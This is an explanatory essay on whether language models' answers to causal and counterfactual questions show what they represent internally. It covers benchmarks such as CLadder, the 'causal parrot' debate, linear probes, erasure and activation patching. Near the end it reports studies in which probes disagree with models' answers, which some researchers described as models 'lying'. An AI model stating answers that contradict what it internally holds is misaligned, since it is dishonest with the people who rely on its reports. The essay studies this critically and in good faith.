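# Do language models' answers to causal and counterfactual questions show what they represent internally?

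## What is a causal question, and what does it mean for a model to represent its answer?

A causal question is about what causes something, what an action would lead to, or how a past event would have gone if one thing had been different. Large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, answer such questions fluently, and researchers have built tests that score the answers. People usually take a good score as evidence that the model has grasped something about cause and effect, and a bad score as evidence that it has not. In both cases they are inferring what goes on inside the model from its output, and either inference can be wrong.

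*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) uses "anti-commonsense" test items, in which the stipulated facts support an answer that everyday knowledge would reject. For example, a short prompt describes an imaginary world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, then asks whether smoking causes lung cancer there. The correct answer is No. A model that answers Yes may not have encoded the stipulation. It may also have encoded it and computed what follows, but still answered Yes because nearly all the relevant text it learned from describes smoking as a cause of cancer. The output is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which failure occurred.

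To tell the two failures apart, we need to say what the right answer consists of and what it would mean for a model to represent that answer internally.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Association concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. The shop can't determine this effect from its sales records, because earlier price rises happened in circumstances that may also have changed what customers did. A counterfactual question concerns a particular case that is already over,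 such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. In symbols, the three levels are P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(y_x | x′, y′). The last is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

All three have definite answers once we have a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines this as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; a function for each explained variable, which produces its value from its causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves everything else unchanged.

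A causal graph shows which variables in such a model depend on which others, but not the form of that dependence. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim construct the graph by drawing a point for each explained variable, an arrow from A to B whenever A appears in the function for B, and a two-headed dashed arrow between variables whose background factors overlap or correlate.

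A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers at the three levels can differ. In an imaginary population, a quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Most of the resistant patients, and nobody else, have high blood pressure, and physicians prescribe a certain drug mostly to people with high blood pressure. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

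Of the patients who took the drug, 74% lived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so someone who only observed them would conclude that the drug helps. Yet if everybody took it, 25% would live, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looked good because it went mainly to people who were likely to live anyway. Of the patients who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved only about 2%, namely the resistant ones. No experiment could produce the 2% figure directly, since nobody can revive these patients and treat them.

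Bareinboim and colleagues generalize the example by proving that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level. Pearl had concluded in 2018 that machine learning systems, which fit functions to data, were limited to association. That conclusion is less secure for language models, because the restriction applies to data that contain no causal information, and text is full of it. People write down the results of experiments, and a test prompt may state outright that smoking prevents cancer. The hierarchy therefore does not settle whether a language model that answers an interventional question correctly does so for the right reason.

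### A counterfactual in numbers

In the simple structural causal model Y = X + U, X is the cause, Y is the effect, and U is background noise that averages 0 and does not depend on X. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers to learn a more general version of this model. Suppose we observe one case, with X = 1 and Y = 3. What would Y have been had X been 0?

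The calculation has three steps. First, we infer the background U, which was 2 in this case because 3 = 1 + U. Second, we change the cause by setting X to 0. Third, we predict Y with the same U and get Y = 0 + 2 = 2.

In the interventional question, we set X to 0 and know nothing else about the case. U could be anything, so the best prediction for Y is its average, 0. The counterfactual answer is 2 instead of 0 only because it uses what we learned about this case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives a physical example. If we ask how an object would have moved had a robot gripped it from another side, we must keep the object's mass and friction the same. Otherwise we could not attribute the difference in motion to the grip.

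They also point out that two structural models may predict the same results for every experiment and still give different counterfactual answers. Suppose, in the example above, that U is distributed symmetrically around 0 and the rule becomes Y = U when X is 0 but Y = 1 − U when X is 1. Every experiment on X gives the same distribution of results as before. But observing X = 1 and Y = 3 now implies U = −2, so had X been 0, Y would have been −2, not 2 as under the original rule. A fair counterfactual test therefore has to tell the language model the mechanism, or enough about it to rule out the rival. If the prompt doesn't, an answer marked wrong may be correct for a different mechanism that also fits the prompt.

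### From a prompt to a Yes or a No

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a small neural network transforms the result, and the layer adds these contributions to the vector it received. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state.

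At the last word of the prompt, the model can use attention to draw on all the earlier text. It computes the next word only from the final layer's hidden state at that position. A linear map turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If Yes gets 0.7 and No gets 0.2, the model's stated answer is Yes. When a model writes out reasoning first, each new word joins the text and gets its own hidden states, so the answer depends on vectors computed after the question ended.

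The final linear map is only one way to read a hidden state. A researcher can train a separate classifier on the same vector, or on one from an earlier layer, and the classifier may return the correct answer, No, where the model outputs Yes. Whether this shows that the model "had" the right answer depends on what "had" means.

### Decodable, used, and good for more than one task

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation, and finds three standards of increasing strictness. Under the most lenient, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Under the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. Under the strictest, the system must actually use the information.

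For language models, the lenient usage rules out almost nothing. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) points out that as long as different prompts lead to different hidden states, anything that can be extracted from the prompt can also be extracted from the hidden state. The smoking prompt contains the word "prevents", so a clever enough method could get the right answer from the hidden state, much as it could from the prompt itself. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much more processing before a simple reader could extract it.

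Three senses are worth keeping apart instead, and the rest of the discussion needs all of them.

Information is *decodable* when a simple classifier can recover it from a model's hidden states. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and leaves the language model unchanged. It should be simple because a powerful classifier could work out the answer by itself. But even information that is easy to decode may have no effect on the model's output. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to name the category of an object in a picture. A linear probe could also recover the object's pose from the network's middle layers, although the task did not require it.

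Information is *used* when removing or altering it inside the model changes the output in the expected way. The evidence comes from interventions such as activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Neuroscientists apply the same standard to brains. One reason to think that a certain region of a monkey's cortex represents the direction of motion is that interfering with the region alters the monkey's judgments of direction. Even this kind of evidence can leave it unclear what is represented. Researchers have known for decades that a structure in the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and mediates prey-catching, but they still debate what exactly it represents. This is why the definition requires the output to change in the expected way. If damaging a hidden state merely makes a model's answers erratic, the state affected the answers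 somehow, but this doesn't show that it represented the causal claim in the prompt.

In the most demanding sense, what a model represents must guide it across many tasks. Yetman (2025) proposes something similar in *Representation in large language models*. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but does not insist that they are necessary. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink in stock at the printer's. He uses the map to navigate the streets but does nothing that depends on the ink, so it represents only the streets.

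Yetman does not require that a representation be used successfully. A map is still a map even if someone always holds it the wrong way round and gets lost. That seems right, and it matters for the smoking case, because a model could then have a correct internal representation and still answer wrongly if later processing misuses it. The representation itself can also be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes the possibility of misrepresentation among its criteria for calling a state a representation. If a model is given "smoking prevents cancer" and enters the state that normally accompanies "smoking causes cancer", it has misrepresented the prompt. If it enters the correct state but still outputs Yes, the error occurs later in its processing.

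Guidance requires much more than good performance on one task, as an experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen in training. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet. A model whose predictions rested on Newton's mechanics should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The law of gravity implied by its outputs looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on which slice of the data was used. The experiment shows that a model can predict very accurately without the general understanding its accuracy suggests. It does not show how often large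 language models fail in this way, because the network was specialised and had seen only orbits.

A successful linear probe is evidence only that information can be decoded from a model's hidden states. Vafa and colleagues observe that when several descriptions of a situation can be decoded, a probe cannot identify which one the model relies on. Patching and erasure can provide evidence that the model uses the information, but only on the task tested. Behaviour can also provide evidence of use if the experimenter varies the input carefully. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs snapped at cardboard cut-outs just as they snap at worms, which suggests that the frogs rely only on features that worms and cut-outs share. By the same reasoning, if a model's answer flips whenever an experimenter replaces "prevents" with "causes" and changes nothing else, then something inside the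 model is using the stipulated relation, though we cannot tell from the answers where or in what form.

The same holds for the probabilities a model gives to different continuations of a story, and for its choices when it has to act. These are implicit measures, which researchers use to infer what a model knows without asking it. Because they can cover many kinds of task, they are also the natural way to test for guidance in the demanding sense. A single stated answer is weak evidence, since habit, luck and inference can all produce it.

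### Signal inside, answer outside

Ding and Zhang compare the internal evidence with the stated answer in a two-by-two table. They use the names in quotation marks. "Causal Parrot" comes from a 2023 paper by Zečević and colleagues, who warned that language models may repeat causal statements without reasoning causally.

| | Stated answer right | Stated answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal signal present** | (a) The hidden state carries the answer that the evidence supports, and the model gives it. | (b) "Causal Tongue-Tie": the hidden state carries the supported answer, and the model gives the other one. |
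| **Internal signal absent** | (c) "Causal Parrot": the model gives the right answer with no sign inside that it registered the evidence. | (d) The model shows no sign of having registered the evidence, and answers wrongly. |

An ordinary test counts both (a) and (c) as passes and both (b) and (d) as failures. In the smoking case, a model that never took in the stipulation belongs in (d), and one that took it in but still gave its usual answer belongs in (b). If the stipulation is instead that smoking causes cancer, a model can answer correctly without taking it in, which puts it in (c).

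"Present" has a narrow meaning here. Ding and Zhang count the signal as present when a linear probe recovers the supported answer, recovers the opposite answer from a matched prompt with the causal direction reversed, and does so where comparable control readings stay at chance. This shows that the answer can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, which is a problem even for (a), the cell that looks safest. If a prompt says that smoking causes cancer, and the model's hidden state registers this and the model outputs Yes, the item goes into (a). But the Yes may have come from habit, without the model using the signal, in which case the model has parroted its answer as much as any model in (c). Anti-commonsense items help because habit and evidence favor different answers, so a right answer is hard to attribute to habit.

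In the lower row, a linear probe that finds nothing shows only that the information is not in linear form where the researcher looked. The model may still represent it at another layer or in a format that the probe cannot read. It is also hard to sort individual items with much confidence. On a Yes/No question, a random guess is right half the time, and so is a probe that has learned nothing, so the table describes rates over many items better than it describes any one reply.

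## What do right and wrong answers on causal tests show?

Researchers usually test a model's causal knowledge by asking it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Much of this work uses CLadder, a set of about 10,000 questions that Jin and colleagues published in 2023. Ding and Zhang took their anti-commonsense items from CLadder, and their probe recovered the right answer on those items far more often than the models stated it.

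### How CLadder builds a question

Every CLadder item begins as a causal graph of two-valued variables, such as whether an alarm rings. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), the graphs cover standard situations such as confounding, where two variables share a cause, and mediation, where one variable affects another through a third. A program computes the answer to a query about the graph, and a text template turns the graph and query into an English question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the question states the graph and all the numbers needed, so a model can answer it without outside facts.

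In one item, a husband sets an alarm with probability 0.77. The alarm rings with probability 0.76 if he sets it and 0.26 if he doesn't. The question is whether the alarm is less likely to ring than to stay silent. The answer is No, because the probability of ringing is 0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 0.645.

That question is about association, and the calculation would be the same whichever variable caused the other. A model could also answer correctly by comparing 0.76 with one half, or by guessing.

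CLadder also asks about interventions and counterfactuals. The alarm can illustrate both if we assume that nothing influences both the husband and the alarm. If somebody made sure that the alarm was set, it would ring with probability 0.76. Now suppose that the husband set it and it rang, and we ask whether it would have rung if he hadn't set it. The probabilities of ringing when set (0.76) and when unset (0.26) don't determine the exact answer, because they don't determine the probability that the alarm would ring whether or not it was set. That probability is at most 0.26 and at least 0.02, the amount by which 0.76 and 0.26 together exceed 1. Dividing these bounds by 0.76 gives a chance of between about 3% and 34% that the alarm would have rung anyway. It would probably have stayed silent, so a Yes/No question can have a definite answer even when the exact probability is unknown.

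The items also differ in how they relate to everyday knowledge. Besides the anti-commonsense items, there are commonsense items, which describe relations most people would expect, and nonsense items, which use invented words. If a model does well only on the commonsense items, it is probably relying on everyday knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because changing the names of variables can lower a model's score even when the problem stays the same. *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Babu Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) tested a range of models on all three subsets and all three levels of question. Larger models tended to do better, but every model had difficulty, especially with counterfactuals.

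### The parrot argument

A model might answer causal questions correctly only because people have written the answers down. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) used this suspicion to argue that language models "cannot be causal". They ask how models that learn only by observing text can ever get interventional questions right, given the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues.

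Their explanation is that a model can learn a causal fact from a sentence that reports it, without having to work the fact out. Their example is the correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has, which probably reflects the country's wealth. We can't learn from the figures for chocolate and laureates whether eating more chocolate would produce more laureates, but we can learn this from an article saying that chocolate has no effect on prizes.

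Zečević and colleagues call a structural causal model "meta" when its observational distribution contains the answers to interventional questions about another structural causal model. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. On this view, the model is like someone who has read that temperature falls with altitude but has never measured it.

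They concede that it would be extremely hard to trace the relevant facts to their sources or to show that repeating them minimises the training error. Their experiments therefore test only whether models give the right answers. On 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, GPT-3 scored 45% and two other models of its time scored 50% and 20%. GPT-4, which they added later, got all 20 right, but they suspect it had been trained on their questions, which were already online. The older models' erratic scores are consistent with the conjecture, but they are equally consistent with the models reasoning badly.

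Kıcıman and colleagues made the opposing case in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). Their methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 97% at telling which of two variables causes the other and 92% on a counterfactual task, both higher than earlier algorithms. Zečević and colleagues reply that a model can pass the cause-and-effect test by recall, because it sees only the names of the variables, such as altitude and temperature, and none of the measurements. This criticism of the test seems right, but it doesn't show that models can only recall.

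Others question how much the word "parrot" should imply. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) accepts that language models absorb regularities of scientific writing instead of experimenting, but argues that these regularities track real causal structure because the writers understood it. Miller and colleagues, who trained small transformers on counterfactual problems, report preliminary evidence from controlled training that language models can generate counterfactual stories, which would make "cannot" too strong if it holds up.

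I think the best reply to the conjecture is in the parrot paper's own results. Some of its chains use the invented words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 answered all six of those questions correctly, though no text it learned from describes what Quab causes. A defender of the conjecture would have to say that the model recites the general rule that causes link into chains. But applying a general rule to new terms is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. Zečević and colleagues also allow that a model is "causal" with respect to a particular question if it answers with the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. The remaining dispute is over how far a model can go beyond the facts it has read, and settling it requires tests whose answers the model could not have read.

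### Tests that take recall away

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) generates new questions from computer programs and arithmetic problems, with two versions of each. In one problem, Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and a service fee for each tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost. The interventional version states that the fee is $0.50. The counterfactual version leaves it out, so the model must first infer this background fact from what happened. Six discounted trays cost $350.88, which leaves $3 in fees, or $0.50 a tray, so eleven trays would have cost $648.78. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many earlier "counterfactual" tests skip this inference, because they state every quantity and the model can redo the sum with a new number.

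Hiding the fee made every tested model less accurate on these problems. GPT-4o fell from 93% to 69%, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 95% to 82%. In the programming version, the model is given a short program and its output for one input, and has to work out what the output could have been for another input. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were nearly perfect when the prompt revealed the program's hidden numbers. When the prompt didn't reveal them, OpenAI's o4-mini gave exactly the right set of answers for 74% to 90% of the programs with one hidden number, depending on the type of program, and for 42% of those with three. The paper's summary that such models get less than half of the counterfactual questions right is accurate only for the programs with three hidden numbers.

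Because the programs are new, failures of recall can't explain the drop. Vashishtha and colleagues attribute it to the backward step, but that step also adds computation. With three hidden numbers and one observed output, many combinations may fit, and an answer counts as exactly right only if it lists every output that could follow. The sample prompt for this type doesn't give a range for the hidden numbers. The low score therefore combines failures to see that the hidden numbers must be inferred with failures to finish the search. To separate the two, the researchers had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning for planning and for execution. Under the grading instructions, a solution that starts by trying all possible hidden numbers gets the lowest planning mark, but trying numbers and keeping those that fit is a valid, though slow, way to infer them.

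*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests for a different shortcut, giving similar answers to similar questions. It pairs questions about the same three events. "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" has the answer No, and "Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams?" has the answer Yes. One question from each pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, so a model that copies the answer from the most similar training question will get the test question wrong. Other sets of three events have the opposite causal structure, so a model can't learn that one form of question always has the answer Yes.

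They tested only Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is very small by current standards. The table gives its accuracy on three kinds of structure: a common cause, a chain, and two causes of one effect.

| Training on CausalFlip | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Answers only | 52% | 64% | 66% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89% | 69% | 86% |
| Reasoning steps, gradually dropped from the training signal | 90% | 76% | 85% |

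Wang and colleagues conclude that training on answers alone leaves the model dependent on surface similarity. Their results support a weaker conclusion: this training mostly failed to help the model, but there is no sign that it misled it. A model that copied the answer of the nearest training question would score well below 50%, and this one never did.

The large gains in the lower rows are also hard to attribute to reasoning alone. The reasoning steps in training state the causal structure, for example that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams, and the matching test question is about the same events. The model may have remembered the structure and drawn the other conclusion from it, which would take more than word-matching but would still rely partly on recall.

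### Scores in late 2026

The difficulties that researchers reported in 2023 and 2025 applied to the models of those years, and none of these results describes the strongest current models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), a study of CLadder, reports scores between about 70% and 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, most above 90%. GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96% on *CausalDS* (2026), which sets causal tasks for agents that analyse data.

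High scores may come from shortcuts rather than causal reasoning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* examines the code that generates CLadder and finds that it makes answers predictable at three levels, each of which could provide such a shortcut. The study also deletes information needed to calculate the answers. This is a good check, because a model that still beats chance without that information must be relying on something other than calculation.

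It is harder to find a shortcut when the model has to produce the whole causal mechanism. Batzoglou (2026), in *ReplaySCM*, shows models the results of several interventions on a small system of true/false variables and asks for a rule for each variable. A program then runs the proposed rules under new interventions. When the prompt did not reveal the order of the variables, GPT-5.4 reproduced all the results, old and new, on 29% of the problems. A conventional search program managed 54%. (The language models had no tools and one attempt.)

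GPT-5.4 got the complete set of arrows right only 28% of the time, but its answers in the other cases were still partly right. Its proposed arrows had an F1 score of 0.89 against the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and both missing and extra arrows lower the score. Scoring only complete answers would ignore most of the structure it got right.

### When the marking is wrong

Scoring can also mark correct answers wrong. Some tests ask the model for a formula, and the usual scoring method compares it, as a string, with the formula in the answer key. In the alarm example, P(ring | do(set)) and P(ring | set) are the same number, because we assumed that nothing influences both the husband and the alarm. If the key has one and the model writes the other, this method marks the model wrong.

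*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a checker built to catch such cases. It applies the rules of probability and of do-calculus, Pearl's system for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. When the causal graph allows it, do-calculus lets us drop an irrelevant observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention that has no effect. DoVerifier tries sequences of these steps and accepts the model's formula if one links it to the answer key.

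On CLadder, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 58% under string matching to 94% under DoVerifier, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 57% to 73%. Two models that already wrote formulas in the style of the answer key gained only 2 and 4 points. When GPT-4o was the judge instead, it passed only 66% of one model's answers, although 88% of them matched the key exactly, so it must have rejected many answers identical to the key.

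Most of the equivalences DoVerifier found turned an interventional formula into an observational one. These answers should be marked correct, since the two formulas are equal in those graphs. For the same reason, such items cannot show whether a model distinguishes observing from intervening. DoVerifier can also use a causal graph that the model wrote, in which case a formula may pass because it is valid in a mistaken graph. None of this affects tests that ask only for Yes or No, because those answers have hardly any wording to misjudge. He and colleagues also note that some recent frontier models come close to a perfect score on CLadder, so string matching may lower their scores on it only slightly.

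### From a wrong answer to a missing representation

If a model does much better than chance on questions that block the shortcuts, information about the right answer must have passed through its hidden states, because the model computes its output from them. We learn less from wrong answers, because the hidden states may have contained the information without it determining the output, as in the smoking example.

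In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from wrong answers. They gave seven models more than 18,000 sentences and asked whether each one stated a direct cause, a hedged or conditional cause, a correlation, or no relationship. The sentences were conclusions from medical abstracts and paraphrases of them. Six of the models had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes the older abstracts. Those six could not have seen the newer abstracts, which date from after 2024.

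Accuracy ranged from 18% to 33%; random guessing would give 25%. For the models trained on the Pile, accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between old and new sentences. When the models had to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, they picked the original 24.8% of the time, again about chance. The researchers also measured entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 1.39 when the probability is spread evenly over four. The models without further training to follow instructions had entropies of 1.32 to 1.35, so they were close to guessing. Qwen-7B was the most accurate, at 33%, but it usually put more than 95% of its probability on its choice. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues infer that the failures come from a "lack of structured causal representation" rather than from too little exposure to causal text.

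The results count against some explanations. Having the abstracts in the training data did not by itself make these models good at the task, and they did not favour wording they might have memorised. Qwen's errors did not come from wavering between two labels.

This falls well short of showing that a representation is missing. The Pile contained the abstracts but not the labels, so there was little reason to expect that training on a sentence would help a model classify it later. Entropy and calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) both describe the final layer's output probabilities. Those probabilities would be flat if the model had not represented the causal wording, but also if it had represented the wording and could not connect it with the option labels, which is quite possible for small models without instruction training. Before attributing the failure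 to causal representation in particular, we would want to see the same models succeed at a four-way question about something else in the same format.

On 60% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model, the models consistently gave the same wrong label to a sentence and its paraphrases, which suggests they were not purely guessing. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the sentences are ambiguous, but a general bias toward one label would also produce it.

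The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that they cannot tell whether the models never acquired the causal patterns or acquired them but failed to apply them. They suggest probing the models' internal representations as one way to find out.

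## How is an answer read from hidden states, and when does it count as the model's own?

Researchers usually train a linear probe on a model's hidden states to find out whether the model computed the right answer even though it gave a wrong one. We write many prompts like the one about an imaginary world in which smoking prevents cancer, using different causes and effects. The correct answer is Yes for half of the prompts and No for the other half. We run the model on each prompt and save its hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token, before the model has written anything. Each prompt gives us a vector h and a label, 1 for Yes and 0 for No.

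The probe computes the probability of Yes as σ(w·h + b). The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If h were (2, −1), with w = (0.5, 1.5) and b = 0.2, the sum would be 1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. The probe would give Yes a probability of 0.43, so its answer would be No. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

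A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe can often fit a few hundred training examples perfectly even if the labels are nonsense. We therefore judge it on new prompts. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,600 requests to an AI agent to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it would change something in the world. They chose the best layer on a separate set of requests and tested on 920 others. In four open models, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests. The same models did much worse when asked to classify the requests in words, but they had seen only four examples, far fewer than the probes.

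Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Selectivity

A probe can also do well on new prompts by using information in the hidden states other than the property we care about. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one random label, used wherever the word occurred, and trained new probes to predict those labels. A probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

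A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, and the 26-point difference is its selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network could memorise most of the random labels, its success on the real ones is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

Shuffling the labels of all the examples would be a less demanding check, because no probe can predict fully random labels on new prompts. The comparison would mainly catch mistakes such as test items leaking into the training set. The control labels should follow something that the probe might exploit. For causal questions, we could assign a random answer to each story, such as the one about smoking and cancer or the one about husbands and alarms, and see whether a probe learns these answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden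 States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to probes that predict success or failure from states at different positions in a chain of thought. Such a probe might only be recognising the position, so the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still had a higher AUROC than the controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

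*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because random labels make an unnatural task, in which "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels fell substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. That accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, and low selectivity may partly reflect how clearly the states identify each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the property is genuinely encoded, and low selectivity as inconclusive.

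### The logit lens

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no labels from the experimenter. It applies the model's own final linear map to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "No" outranks "Yes" at layer 20 but "Yes" outranks "No" at the end, the later layers have reversed the ranking.

The logit lens can miss information that earlier layers hold in another format, and it reads only the next token. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used it on descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care, and tracked words such as "emergency" and "ambulance". Even when the model's reply identified the danger, these words ranked on average about 13,400th of 152,064 tokens at the last layer. They infer that the model processes hazards through distributed representations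 rather than particular words. A simpler explanation is that a reply recommending an ambulance rarely begins with the word "ambulance". The lens is better suited to Yes/No questions, where the next token is the answer.

### Erasure and patching

Neither a probe nor the logit lens changes anything in the model. To test whether the model uses the information a probe has found, researchers remove that information from the hidden state and check how the output changes. The simplest way is to project out the probe's direction w: h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ, where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. Afterwards, the original probe gives the same output for every prompt.

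The information may survive erasure, however. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden state stores the answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it relies on the first copy, even though the answer is still there, and doesn't change if it relies on the second, even though the model uses the answer.

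Information can also survive erasure in real networks. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s has so far contained an odd number of 1s. In one model, a probe was 0.987 accurate before erasure, and a newly trained probe was 0.988 accurate afterward. The remedy is to keep erasing and retraining the probe until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two small pretrained models, this reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, against less than 3% for the random directions. In one case, erasing a single direction had reduced it by only 0.02%, which a researcher might have reported as proof that the model ignored the information. Repeated erasure still leaves behind anything the model stores nonlinearly.

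Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. We run the model on "smoking causes cancer" and on "smoking prevents cancer", copy a hidden state from the first run into the second, and see whether the second run's answer changes from No to Yes. If it does, the copied state contains information the model uses. A whole hidden state also contains much other information, so the two prompts should differ as little as possible.

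A finer version copies only the part of the hidden state along one direction v. The new state is h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v. If the source prompt has the value 5 along v and the base prompt has 2, we add three units of v and leave the rest unchanged. This method can also mislead. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which such an edit changed the output through a pathway that was otherwise dormant.

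### When probes and answers disagree

By 2023 several studies had found that probes were more accurate than models' answers, and some researchers described this as models "lying". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer might give Yes a probability of 0.7, while a probe gives it 0.1.

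Such confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets. Mostly, either the probe or the model was unsure. The probes' confidence matched their accuracy better than the models' did, which explained much of the probes' advantage. That advantage was often small. On BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions, GPT-J's answers were right 61.8% of the time and the probe's 62.5%. A suitably weighted average of the model's and the probe's predictions beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the model's answers contained information the probe had missed.

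Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where the probe scored 71.0% and GPT-J 50.4%, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably have changed this result. They also trained GPT2-XL on correct answers and compared it with a probe on the original model. The retrained model was more accurate on two datasets, by 6.9% and 4.0%, and the probe was more accurate on the third, by 1.7%. Part of the usual accuracy gap between probes and models' answers may therefore come from the training that only the probe received.

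Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised a different doubt, about probes trained without labels. Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search, which presents each question twice, once followed by Yes and once by No. It looks for a probe whose two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1 and are not both near one half. For each question it minimises

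(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can behave this way, whereas the hope had been that little in a model besides its knowledge would. Suppose half of the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed". If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for banana, and the reverse for shed, both terms are zero, which is the best possible score, but the probe has learned only which word was there.

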